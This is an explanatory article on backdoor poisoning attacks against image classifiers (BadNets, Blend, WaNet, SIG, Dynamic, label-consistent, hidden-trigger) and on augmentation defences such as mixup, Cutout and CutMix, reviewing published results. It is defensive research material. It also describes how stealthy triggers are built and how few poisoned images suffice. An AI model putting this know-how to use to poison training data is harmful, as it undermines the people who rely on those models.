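# Data augmentation defences against stealthy backdoor attacks on neural networks

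## How backdoor attacks work and what makes a trigger stealthy

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "stop sign". It learns to do this from a large set of labelled pictures, called the training set, by adjusting its internal weights until its answers match the labels. In a backdoor attack, someone who can alter part of the training set makes the network also learn to associate a pattern, called the trigger, with a label the attacker has chosen, called the target label. This association has no effect on ordinary pictures, but when the attacker adds the trigger to a picture, the network returns the target label whatever the picture shows.

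*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated a backdoor attack on a traffic-sign detector. The researchers trained the detector on images of American road signs, some of which had a small sticker on the sign and a false label. On signs without the sticker, its accuracy was within three percentage points of that of a detector trained on clean data, but it misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it.

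Some defences use data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of the images. Mild alterations include mirroring and cropping, while stronger ones blend or splice two images together. If the alterations damage the trigger often enough, the network may never learn to associate it with the attacker's chosen label. Whether this works depends on what the trigger looks like, how much of the image it covers and what label comes with it, and attackers have varied all three.

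### Poisoning a training set

*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the augmentation method AttentionMix, describes the usual procedure. The attacker starts with a clean training set of image-label pairs (x, y) and picks some of them. To each chosen image, the attacker applies a trigger function G, which might stamp a square on the image or warp it slightly, to get x′ = G(x). The attacker then sets the label to the target label y_t and puts the poisoned samples (x′, y_t) back among the untouched images. The victim trains on the whole set as usual. To use the backdoor later, the attacker applies G to any new image.

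Three numbers describe a backdoor attack. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned. Benign accuracy is the network's accuracy on ordinary test images. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the network assigns to the target label. A defender wants this rate to be low.

Most of this research uses the CIFAR-10 benchmark, which contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten equal classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attacker modifies 5,000 training images. Zhu and colleagues ran an attack called WaNet at this rate, with "airplane" as the target label and no defence, and measured a benign accuracy of 94.21% and an attack success rate of 95.84%. The network therefore classified 9,421 of the 10,000 ordinary test images correctly. When the trigger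 was added to the 9,000 test images that do not show airplanes, the network classified about 8,626 of them as airplanes.

Even a perfect defence would leave the attack success rate above zero. A clean network with 94% accuracy still misclassifies 6% of images, and if its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, it assigns the target label to about 0.7% of images from other classes. Rates around or below 1% therefore amount to no backdoor, and differences between them mean little. The rate also depends on whether images of the target class are counted. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) excludes them, as do Zhu and colleagues. The formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not, so a clean CIFAR-10 network would score about 10% with airplane as the target class, simply for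 recognising airplanes.

A backdoor attack can succeed with a poisoning rate far below 10%. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the original patch attack on CIFAR-10, 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough to plant a backdoor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed around 50 in a face-recognition set of about 600,000. Such small numbers make it hard to defend a model by finding and discarding the poisoned images. If 5,000 images were poisoned, a filter that caught 98% of them would still leave 100, more than the patch attack needed.

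### What the attacker and the defender can do

These defences all make roughly the same assumptions about the attacker and defender. The attacker can modify the training data freely but does not control the network's design or how the victim trains it. The defender fully controls the training but does not know the trigger, the target label, the poisoning rate, or even whether the data is poisoned. Usually the defender also has no trusted clean images to check against. This last condition is stricter than the norm. *SoK*, a review of 183 backdoor defences (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), describes access to a clean held-out set as a standard assumption in the literature. The stricter condition suits a company that trains on pictures from the internet and may not be able to afford a verified clean subset.

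Many of the attacks were designed for an attacker who controls training. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who outsources training to a dishonest contractor, and WaNet likewise assumes that the attacker trains the network and hands it over finished. To test a defence that works during training, researchers have to keep the poisoned images but give up the attacker's control over training, which changes the attack and may weaken it. The original WaNet paper reports an attack success rate of 99.55% on CIFAR-10, while Zhu and colleagues measured 95.84%. The two groups' training set-ups also differed in other respects, so the gap has no single explanation.

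### Three kinds of stealth

A backdoored network passes the usual test on held-out clean images because those images contain no trigger. The poisoned data, or some regularity in how the network responds to the trigger, might still reveal the attack. Attackers have worked on making the trigger hard to see, making it different for each image, and leaving the labels correct. An attack can have one of these properties without the others, so calling it "stealthy" is vague without specifying which one.

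The distinction matters in practice because Abad and colleagues found that most defence papers test only against attacks that use simple visible patches and wrong labels. The table describes the six attacks that recur in tests of augmentation defences. Its last column gives the attack success rates that Zhu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with no defence beyond ordinary crops and flips.

| Attack | Extent of trigger | Hard to see | Differs by image | Labels | Attack success rate |
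|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | local | no | no | wrong | 100% |
| Blend | whole image | partly | no | wrong | 99.76% |
| WaNet | whole image | yes | no | wrong | 95.84% |
| Dynamic | local, position varies | no | yes | wrong | 95.18% |
| SIG | whole image | partly | no | correct | 64.79% |
| Label-consistent | local | no | no | correct | 94.73% to 96.93% |

Unlike the other attacks, BadNets uses a visible trigger. The trigger covers only a small part of the image. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner of handwritten digits, and Zhu and colleagues used a square of two by two pixels (4 of 1,024) in the upper left corner of CIFAR-10 images. Anyone who looks closely can see the trigger and that the label is wrong, since a picture of a frog with a square in the corner is labelled an airplane.

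Blend, an attack from Chen and colleagues, makes its trigger hard to see by spreading a second picture faintly over the whole image. The poisoned image is α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the original image, k is the pattern, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, and α is the blend ratio. With α at 0.1, the value in the CIFAR-10 tests, a pixel of brightness 200 under a black part of the cartoon drops to 180. Chen and colleagues note that the attacker can keep α small in the training data, where someone might look, and raise it when using the backdoor, which makes the attack more reliable.

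*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a subtle warp of the whole image as its trigger instead of an added pattern, so a poisoned image looks as if seen through slightly uneven glass. The attack places a coarse grid of control points over the image (four by four in the experiments), shifts each point by a small random amount, interpolates the shifts smoothly to every pixel, and resamples the image. Every poisoned image gets the same warp. When these were the only warped images in the training data, the network tended to learn pixel-level traces of the resampling rather than the warp itself, which made the backdoor easy to detect. Nguyen and Tran therefore poisoned 10% of the data and applied randomly altered versions of the warp to another 20%, which kept their correct labels. The network then had to learn the particular warp to fit the data. As a result, defenders cannot assume that a warped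 training image is poisoned.

SIG adds faint vertical stripes to the whole image. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, define the brightness added at column j of an image m columns wide as Δ·sin(2πjf/m). For traffic signs they use Δ = 20 and f = 6, so brightness rises and falls by up to 20 steps out of 255, six times across the image. They call the stripes almost, though not perfectly, invisible.

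Nguyen and Tran tested how well triggers hide by asking 40 people to sort 25 genuine traffic signs from 25 triggered ones for each of several attacks, after teaching them how the attack worked. With WaNet, participants got 28.0% of all images wrong and missed 38.6% of the triggered ones. They missed only 2.7% of triggered images with SIG and 1.4% with Blend, compared with 8.7% with a plain patch. Nguyen and Tran also invented WaNet, and their trained participants were harder to fool than someone skimming 50,000 thumbnails would be. Still, these results support calling only WaNet's trigger invisible, and those of Blend and SIG faint.

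Defenders can search for a fixed trigger because the same pattern turns any image into the target label. Nguyen and Tran (2020) avoided this in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* by using a different trigger for each image. In their attack, commonly called Dynamic, a second neural network generates a mask and a colour pattern from each image. To stop the classifier from reacting to generated patterns in general, they also trained it on correctly labelled images that carry a trigger made for another image. The resulting CIFAR-10 classifier assigned the target label to 99.32% of images carrying their own trigger and correctly classified 88.16% of images carrying another image's trigger.

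The Dynamic trigger is local because its mask covers a small part of the image, but that part changes from one image to the next. The trigger is visible, and its inventors concede that the patterns look unnatural, but it is hard to detect by inspecting the network. Heat maps of the image regions behind a network's decision concentrate on the patch in a BadNets-style attack, whereas for Dynamic they spread across the picture, perhaps because the network must compare the trigger with the rest of the image. WaNet's heat maps, too, resemble those of a clean network. Any defence that uses the network's attention to find the trigger must account for this.

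Wrong labels can expose poisoned images. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank a CIFAR-10 training set containing 100 poisoned images from least to most plausible label. The first 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, which were visibly mislabelled. A clean-label attack avoids this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels are correct. If the target is "airplane", the attacker adds the trigger only to images of airplanes.

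A patch attack that uses only correctly labelled images tends to fail. An airplane with a square in the corner is still easy to recognise as an airplane, so the network can classify it without learning the square. When Turner and colleagues tested this restricted attack, even poisoning a quarter of the target class pushed the attack success rate above 50% for only one of the ten classes. Their label-consistent attack makes the image harder to classify before adding the trigger. It uses an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make a separately trained classifier as wrong as possible about the picture while a person still sees an airplane. Because the usual features are no longer reliable, the network learns to rely on the trigger. Seventy-five such images gave an attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes. The labels look correct to a person, but the trigger is as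 visible as any other patch unless the attacker deliberately fades it. It is a local pattern, three pixels by three in the corner in the original attack and the BadNets square in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

SIG, the other clean-label attack in the group, leaves out the perturbation. Barni and colleagues therefore had to poison a large share of the target class, 20% for traffic signs and up to 40% for handwritten digits. Below 20%, the attack on digits quickly weakened. They also often needed stronger stripes at test time than in training. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' finding about unspoiled images and helps explain why SIG has by far the lowest success rate in the table.

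Poisoning rates for clean-label attacks are easy to misread because authors often give them as a share of the target class, not the whole training set. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so 6% of a class is 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set. Zhu and colleagues state a uniform rate of 10% for all their attacks, but they raise it to 50% for SIG on a 12-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection. The 50% must refer to the target class, because clean-label attacks poison only images in that class, which makes up about a twelfth of the training set. The 10% for their clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 is probably also a share of the class, which would be 500 images rather than 5,000.

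### Why networks learn triggers early

A network learns a backdoor trigger much more easily than it learns to recognise a cat. Cats appear in different poses, colours and lighting, and no single feature reliably identifies them, so the network needs many passes through the data to learn a reliable combination of features. A trigger is a single feature repeated in thousands of images, all with the same label. If 10% of the data is poisoned and the network trains on batches of 128 images, each batch contains about 13 poisoned samples, which all push the weights in the same direction.

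In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the training loss (how far the network's answers are from the labels) separately for clean and poisoned images. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training set). For six of them, including BadNets, Blend and Dynamic, the loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two epochs. This loss fell faster for more successful attacks.

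Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily remove this weakness, because a trigger that is hard to learn either fails or requires many more poisoned images, which raises the risk of discovery. SIG was one of the three slower attacks, plausibly because its labels are clean and the network can fit striped airplanes by learning about airplanes. The label-consistent attack, whose images are harder to fit that way, was among the fast ones. Turner and colleagues also found that the network depended on the trigger. When they removed it from their poisoned training images, the network's loss on those images stayed high throughout training, so it had learned the trigger and very little about the rest of the image.

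How quickly a network learns a backdoor varies with the attack, however, and loss is a coarse measure of it. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) tracked six attacks using mutual information, a statistical measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Poisoned samples behaved differently from clean ones during training, in ways that varied between attacks. A defence tuned to the rapid drop in loss under BadNets may therefore misjudge a slower attack.

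Theory also suggests that faint triggers are easier to plant than one might expect. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) compares a network that learns its own features during training with a simpler "lazy" learner whose features stay fixed. At the small poisoning rates typical of very large training sets, the same attack works on the feature-learning network with a trigger about ten times weaker. The loss in benign accuracy grows with the square of the poisoning rate, so it is negligible at low rates. An auditor who relied on the simpler model would therefore underestimate the danger of weak triggers.

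### What ordinary augmentation is for

Crops and flips were introduced to help networks classify new images, not for security. A network trained repeatedly on identical images can memorise accidental details, such as the exact position of an object, and then do worse on new ones. Mirroring an image or shifting it by a few pixels changes those details without changing the correct label. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, this raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images from 87% to 92%.

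Data augmentation can also disturb a trigger. A horizontal flip moves a square from the left corner to the right, and a crop may cut it off. Li and colleagues therefore switched augmentation off in their experiments to give the attacks their full strength. Turner and colleagues found that crops and flips made the label-consistent attack with a pattern in one corner essentially ineffective until they redesigned the trigger to survive them.

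Mild augmentations, such as random crops and flips, achieve little against the other attacks. Zhu and colleagues used both throughout training, and BadNets still succeeded on every triggered test image. Training on 5,000 poisoned images for 200 epochs involves a million presentations of poisoned images, and a good share of them still show the square intact. Cropping is even less effective against a whole-image trigger, because it leaves most of a warp or a blended cartoon in place. Cropping or mirroring an image also leaves its label at full strength, so any trigger that survives is still fully associated with the target label. Augmentations that mix two images can weaken that association as well, because they split the label between the two images' classes.

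## How mixup, Cutout and CutMix act on a trigger

Researchers developed mixup, Cutout and CutMix between 2017 and 2019 to make image classifiers more accurate, not more secure. All three change a training image far more than a crop or flip, and mixup and CutMix also change its label. In 2020 a group based mainly at the University of Maryland tested mixup and CutMix against a simple backdoor attack. CutMix weakened the attack considerably, while mixup failed completely in the harder of two tests. The methods' formulas largely explain this difference.

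### The three formulas

Mixing labels requires writing each one as a list of numbers, one per class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the label for an airplane has a 1 in the airplane position and a 0 in the other nine. A mixed label might have 0.7 for frog and 0.3 for ship. The training loss on an image with that label is lowest when the network outputs the same proportions.

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed blending two whole images, like a double exposure. Given images x_A and x_B with labels y_A and y_B, and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1, the new image and label are:

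x̃ = λ·x_A + (1 − λ)·x_B

ỹ = λ·y_A + (1 − λ)·y_B

Mixup draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When α is 1, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. When α is small, most values lie near 0 or 1, so the mixture looks almost like one of the originals. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10, where mixup cut one standard network's test error from 5.6% to 4.2%.

Another of their experiments shows why mixup looked promising as a defence. They replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. By the end of ordinary training, the network had memorised nearly all the random labels and had a test error of 16.6%. With mixup at α = 8, the network failed to reproduce 86% of them and had a test error of 6.4%. Most backdoor attacks also rely on wrong labels. But images with random labels have nothing in common, so a network has to memorise them one at a time, whereas poisoned samples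 all share the trigger.

Cutout blanks out part of a single image. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, wanted networks to use the whole picture and not rely on a few telling details. The formula is:

x̃ = M ⊙ x

ỹ = y

Here M is a grid the size of the image, with zeros inside a square and ones elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The label stays the same. On CIFAR-10 the square is 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the image. Its centre can fall on any pixel, so part of the square may extend past the edge. DeVries and Taylor found this overhang critical to good accuracy, probably because it leaves some images mostly visible.

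Cutout began as a targeted method that used the network's own feature maps to find and mask the regions the network responded to most strongly. Masking random squares gave the same accuracy on clean images, so the final version dropped the targeting. A defender has a different reason to target, because the region of strongest response in a poisoned image may be the trigger.

CutMix fills the hole with a piece of another image. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, objected that Cutout wastes pixels and that mixup produces unnatural pictures. Their formula is:

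x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B

ỹ = λ·y_A + (1 − λ)·y_B

M is now zero inside a rectangular box. For an image W pixels wide and H pixels high, the box measures W√(1 − λ) by H√(1 − λ), so its area is a fraction 1 − λ of the image. Its centre is equally likely to fall anywhere in the image. If the box extends past the edge, CutMix trims it and resets λ to the fraction of the image that x_A keeps, so the label weights always match the areas. Here x_A is the recipient and x_B the donor, and the donated piece keeps its original coordinates.

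Mixup, Cutout and CutMix do not reduce accuracy on clean data. With one large network on CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues measured a test error of 3.85% with ordinary crops and flips, 3.10% with Cutout, 3.09% with mixup and 2.88% with CutMix. They designed CutMix to make networks identify objects from partial views. This also helps with defence, because a network that can recognise an airplane from its tail relies less on a trigger.

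### Where the box falls

Suppose an attacker puts a 4×4 trigger in the centre of a 32×32 image with the target label "airplane", and CutMix draws λ = 0.5. The pasted box is 32 × √0.5 ≈ 22.6 pixels on each side, so it extends 11.3 pixels from its centre in each direction. The trigger spans coordinates 14 to 18 along each axis.

The box covers this stretch completely if its centre lies between 6.7 and 25.3, a range of 18.6 pixels, or 58% of the image's width. The same must hold vertically, so the box covers the whole trigger in about 34% of draws (0.58 × 0.58). It covers at least part of the stretch if its centre lies between 2.7 and 29.3, or 83% of the width, so it touches the trigger in about 69% of draws. The box covers only part of the trigger in 35% of draws and misses it in 31%.

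The effect depends on whether the poisoned image is the recipient or the donor. The table assumes the other image is clean and comes from a different class. The percentages in its last two columns are the target label's weight in the mixture.

| Position of the box | Share of draws | Poisoned image as recipient | Poisoned image as donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the trigger | 34% | no trigger, 50% to 68% | whole trigger, 32% to 50% |
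| Cuts the trigger | 35% | fragment, 60% to 81% | fragment, 19% to 40% |
| Misses the trigger | 31% | whole trigger, 69% to 87.5% | no trigger, 12.5% to 31% |

The label weights vary because boxes are trimmed at the image edges. A box that misses a central trigger must lie near an edge, where trimming removes much of its area, so the recipient image's label keeps most of its weight.

Without mixing, every poisoned image has an intact trigger and a full target label. CutMix makes the trigger a less reliable guide to the label, because the target label's weight ranges from 32% to 87.5% in images with an intact trigger, and some images have part of the target label but no trigger.

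CutMix moves whatever it removes from one image into another. The published algorithm applies one box to a whole batch and pairs the images by shuffling them, so every image serves once as recipient and once as donor. At λ = 0.5, the batch still contains one intact copy of each central trigger in 65% of draws, and two complementary fragments in the other 35%. In the images with an intact copy, the target label's weight averages about 60%.

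A weight of 60% for "airplane" is still more than any other class receives. The attack succeeds at test time if "airplane" scores highest, so diluting the label is not enough to disable a backdoor. CutMix must also train the network to respond to the picture's real content strongly enough that the correct class outscores "airplane", and whether it does cannot be calculated from the size of the box alone.

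Results are similar at other values of λ. Averaged over all values, the box covers a central trigger in about 35% of draws, cuts it in 30% and misses it in 35%. The trigger's position matters more than λ. At λ = 0.5, the box misses a 2×2 square in the corner in about 83% of draws, and in those draws the image keeps roughly two-thirds of the target label on average. Random crops and flips move the square a little, but CutMix still disturbs a corner trigger much less than a central one.

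Cutout is weaker still by this measure, because the trigger keeps its full label whenever the square misses it. A 16×16 square misses the central 4×4 trigger in about 61% of draws and the corner trigger in about 90%.

mixup never moves or cuts a trigger. It fades it. If a white square of brightness 255 sits on a background of 100, its contrast is 155. After an equal blend with a picture of uniform brightness, the contrast is about 78 and the target label has half its weight. Both always shrink by the same factor, so a faint trigger goes with a small share of the target label and a strong trigger with a large share. A network can learn that relationship as easily as the original one.

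### Triggers that cover the whole image

Much of the argument for CutMix relies on its boxes separating a trigger from its label, which they cannot do when the trigger covers the whole image. This is reasoning from the formulas, not a published result.

Suppose a Blend attack has overlaid a faint cartoon on an image as its trigger. If CutMix pastes a piece of a clean image onto this poisoned image at λ = 0.5, the poisoned image keeps between 50% and 87.5% of the cartoon's area and the same share of the target label. If the piece comes from the poisoned image instead, it carries between 12.5% and 50% of both. The amount of trigger in the mixed image always matches the weight of the target label, as it does with mixup.

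The fragments may also be large enough for the network to recognise. SIG's brightness pattern repeats six times across the image, or once every 5.3 pixels on CIFAR-10. A box 22.6 pixels wide contains about four repetitions, and one trimmed to half that width contains about two. WaNet's warp varies across the image, but CutMix pastes each piece at its original coordinates, so the piece has the same distortion that a triggered test image would have there. Training on such pieces might even teach the network to respond to part of a trigger.

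This conclusion may not hold, because a whole-image trigger is usually faint and the network may need evidence from all over the picture to detect it, so a fragment might teach it very little. mixup could also disrupt such triggers more than visible ones. Where Blend darkens a pixel by 20 steps out of 255, mixing the image equally with a second photograph reduces the change to 10 and obscures it with the second photograph's detail. CutMix still trains the network to recognise objects from partial views, whatever the trigger looks like.

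Whole-image triggers also differ in how they respond to the same defence. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested adversarial training, which finds the small alteration that most increases the network's error on an image, then trains on the altered image with its original label. When the alterations shifted pixels to new positions, the success rate of a BadNets-style patch fell from 100% to 3.03%, but Blend remained largely effective. When they changed pixel brightness instead, Blend's success rate fell from 98.47% to 4.56%. Both kinds of alteration worked against WaNet, although its trigger also covers the whole image.

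Those results do not involve mixing, and the defence reduced accuracy from about 95% to between 84% and 87%. But they show that a trigger's extent does not determine which alterations will damage it. Gao and colleagues also compared the worst-case shifts with random shifts that reduced accuracy by about the same amount. The patch attack's success rate was 44.98% with random shifts and 3.03% with worst-case shifts. Where an alteration falls can matter as much as how strong it is, and CutMix chooses the location at random.

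### Experiments with a patched class

For *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They added 4×4 patches to training images of a randomly chosen target class without changing the labels. This is a clean-label attack with a visible local trigger, but it lacks the adversarial perturbation that makes the label-consistent attack strong. They patched either all 5,000 images of the class (10% of the training set) or a tenth of them (1%).

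Success was measured by adding the patch to test images from one non-target class and counting how many the network assigned to the target class. The usual attack success rate covers all non-target classes, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for attacks such as WaNet.

The first experiments averaged results over only four runs. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiments over 20 runs with different pairs of classes, placing the patch at a random position in each image.

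| Share of target class patched | Study | Neither method | mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2020, 4 runs | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 100% | 2021, 20 runs | 98.3% | 99.8% | 14.1% |
| 10% | 2020, 4 runs | 57% | 42% | 23% |
| 10% | 2021, 20 runs | 45.6% | 23.9% | 7.0% |

CutMix did best in every row. The two studies differ widely on the size of the effect, which is not surprising with four runs and randomly chosen classes, since some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. The figures from 20 runs deserve more weight, but even there CutMix fell well short of a complete defence. Part of the backdoor survived, since 7.0% is several times what a clean network would score on average.

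In the 2021 study, two defences that look for poisoned images by their unusual internal features had little effect on the attack when a tenth of the class carried the patch. The attack succeeded 48.3% of the time with Spectral Signatures and 44.0% with Activation Clustering, compared with 45.6% with no defence. Both defences also lowered accuracy, while CutMix raised it slightly, from 94.3% to 95.1%.

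### Why mixup fails when the whole class is patched

The undefended network's accuracy on clean images fell from 94.3% with a tenth of the target class patched to 85.0% with all of it patched. The target class makes up a tenth of the test set, so this loss of 9.3 percentage points is about what one would expect if the network failed on nearly every unpatched image of that class. It had learned to recognise the patch instead of the object in the images, such as an airplane.

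mixup did not change this. Accuracy stayed at 85.3% and the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. When every training image of an airplane has a patch, every mixture that contains an airplane contains the patch as well. If the airplane contributes 30% of the mixture, the patch appears at 30% strength and the airplane label has a weight of 0.3. If both images are airplanes, the two patches have a combined strength of 100% and the label has its full weight. A network that reads off the strength of the patch therefore gets every airplane label exactly right, and nothing in the training data penalises it for ignoring the airplanes.

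Borgnia and colleagues briefly offer a similar explanation: a network trained with mixup can still associate the target class with the patch, while CutMix may cut the patch apart. In 2021 they put more emphasis on how often CutMix produces mixtures containing part of a target-class image but no patch.

The geometry favours the later explanation. For a 4×4 patch at a random position and λ = 0.5, the box misses the patch in about 52% of draws, covers it in 27% and cuts through it in 20%, so most patches survive whole in one image or another. But when the box covers the patch on a recipient airplane, it leaves a patch-free airplane with at least half of the airplane label. When it misses the patch on a donor airplane, it produces a patch-free piece of airplane with a smaller share of that label. The network can fit those labels only by learning what airplanes look like, which would also explain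 why accuracy recovered to 94.2% with CutMix.

When the attacker patches only a tenth of the class, the other 4,500 images have no patch. Even without mixing, the network has to learn the real features of the class, so it relies less on the patch. mixup can then help, with a drop from 45.6% to 23.9%.

An attacker could seldom patch an entire class unless one supplier provided all its images. The victim might also notice that the trained network fails to recognise that class. The test is still useful because it distinguishes methods that break the link between patch and label from those that only weaken it.

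In one respect, though, both versions of the test are easier on the defender than an ordinary BadNets attack, because a network can learn every label from what the picture shows. When a BadNets attacker adds a patch to a picture of a frog and labels it "airplane", the frog's features point to a different label, and only the patch predicts "airplane". Neither study tested mixup or CutMix against a patch with wrong labels, so their figures do not show how well CutMix stops that attack.

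### Hidden-trigger and label-consistent attacks

The 2021 study also tested two subtler clean-label attacks. The label-consistent attack makes correctly labelled images harder to classify before adding the trigger, while the hidden-trigger attack keeps the trigger out of the training data. The study ran both in a public framework from *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), built to compare poisoning attacks under equal conditions.

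A hidden-trigger attacker who wants frogs classified as airplanes puts a patch on a picture of a frog and records the features that a trained network computes from it. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of an airplane picture, within a small limit, until the network computes nearly the same features from it. The adjusted picture still looks like an airplane to a person, and its label is correct. A network trained on such pictures learns to treat the features of a patched frog as a sign of an airplane. The attacker reveals the patch only at test time.

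| Attack | Neither method | mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-trigger | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Label-consistent | 65% | 25% | 15% |

Mixup and CutMix both helped a great deal, while the filters again did little. The better filter, Activation Clustering, left the attacks with success rates of 55% and 45%. It is less certain whether mixup or CutMix works better. The rates are averages over 20 trials, and all are multiples of 5%, as they would be if each trial counted as a single success or failure. If so, the hidden-trigger attack succeeded in 12 trials with no defence, four with mixup and two with CutMix. The difference between mixup and CutMix could easily be chance, but the fall from 12 to two is much harder to explain that way.

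Attack success rates without a defence also depend heavily on the test conditions. In the original settings, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured success rates of 86% for the label-consistent attack and 69% for the hidden-trigger attack. The hidden-trigger attack's rate fell as low as 18% against ResNet-18. Adding ordinary flips and crops greatly weakened every attack they tried, so a defence tested under such conditions has fewer successful attacks to prevent.

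CutMix's success against hidden triggers does not show that it would work against SIG, although both attacks change the entire training image. The hidden-trigger attacker computes the pixel changes for each image as a whole, so they differ from image to image. A piece of one image therefore need not share any pattern with a piece of another, whereas the stripes of SIG are the same everywhere.

### Repairing a model that is already poisoned

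Around the same time, other researchers used augmentation to remove backdoors after training. The defender fine-tunes a finished network that may contain a backdoor, which means training it a little further on a small set of trusted images. These images contain no triggers or false labels, so augmentation cannot cut up triggers or dilute false labels as it can when training on poisoned data. It can only help the network unlearn an existing link between the trigger and the false label. The defender also needs clean images, which someone training on unverified data may not have.

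Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) made the most systematic attempt in *DeepSweep*. They tested each of 71 image transformations, including rotations, compression, blurring and added noise, on three backdoored networks. They discarded any that pushed accuracy below 70%, then kept the six that most reduced the attacks' success. Three of the six bend, shrink, shift or rotate the image. The other three are versions of a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours and so smooths away small irregularities.

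No single transformation was enough. The best, a random mixture of shifting, rotating and scaling, lowered average attack success on the three networks from 98.8% to 58.3%. DeepSweep therefore works in two stages. The defender first fine-tunes the network for five epochs on 10,000 clean images altered by all six transformations. After that, every incoming image passes through three of the six before the network classifies it. Using three at this stage gave slightly better results than using all six.

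Faint noise spread over the image was the hardest trigger to remove. Fine-tuning alone reduced its success rate from 98.5% to 39.0%. Transforming the input images alone reduced it to 42.0% but also lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 61.0%. Using both stages reduced attack success to 18.0% and left accuracy at 81.0%. Across eight attacks, five of which were not used to choose the transformations, average success fell from 95.4% to 5.3%.

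Average accuracy also fell, from 90.7% to 83.1%, a drop that CutMix does not cause. The 10,000 clean images are a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, and a defender who had that many might train on them instead. Qiu and colleagues expected their six transformations to work against the kinds of triggers they had studied, but excluded natural objects used as triggers, such as a particular pair of glasses.

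Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) needed fewer clean images in *Neural Attention Distillation*, only 5% of the training set. Their method fine-tunes one copy of the backdoored network, then trains the original to match that copy's attention maps, which show where its internal features respond most strongly. In an appendix, they compared this method with simply fine-tuning on images altered by mixup or Cutout, and the table gives the attack success rates. It includes two attacks not yet described. Trojan uses a small square computed from the network itself, and Refool adds a second picture that looks like a reflection in glass.

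| Attack | Extent of trigger | Before repair | mixup | Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | local | 100% | 68.22% | 28.17% |
| Trojan | local | 100% | 96.20% | 50.22% |
| Label-consistent | local | 99.21% | 93.77% | 73.33% |
| Blend | whole image | 99.97% | 99.11% | 15.30% |
| SIG | whole image | 99.91% | 52.11% | 99.95% |
| Refool | whole image | 95.16% | 8.76% | 91.86% |

Cutout worked better than mixup against all three local triggers, while mixup worked better against SIG and Refool. Blend does not fit this pattern. Its trigger covers the whole image, but Cutout removed most of it and mixup had no effect. On average, the attack success rate was 69.69% after mixup and 59.80% after Cutout, compared with 7.22% after attention distillation.

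Li and colleagues concluded that augmentation weakens a backdoor only when the altered images resemble the trigger, so such methods are not general. This would explain some of the results. A mixup image looks much like a photograph with a reflection in it, so a network that trains on many such images with correct or evenly mixed labels may learn not to treat a reflection as a sign of the target class. Cutout's small blank square somewhat resembles the BadNets patch, but its resemblance to the random noise used as the Blend trigger in these tests is harder to see.

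The comparison also put Cutout at a disadvantage. It used a square of three by three pixels, about one twenty-eighth of the area that DeVries and Taylor recommended for CIFAR-10. In the paper's main experiments, plain fine-tuning with crops, flips and a Cutout square nine pixels wide left an average attack success rate of 37.36%, so a larger square might have done better than the appendix suggests. The comparison did not include CutMix.

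Defences designed specifically against backdoors have since largely replaced plain augmentation. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) reported that a variant of CutMix did lower attack success in networks trained without labels. However, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) compared a new method with eight earlier ones on CIFAR-100. These included attention distillation and the method that introduced AttentionMix, but not mixup or CutMix on its own.

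## What mixing plus noise can guarantee

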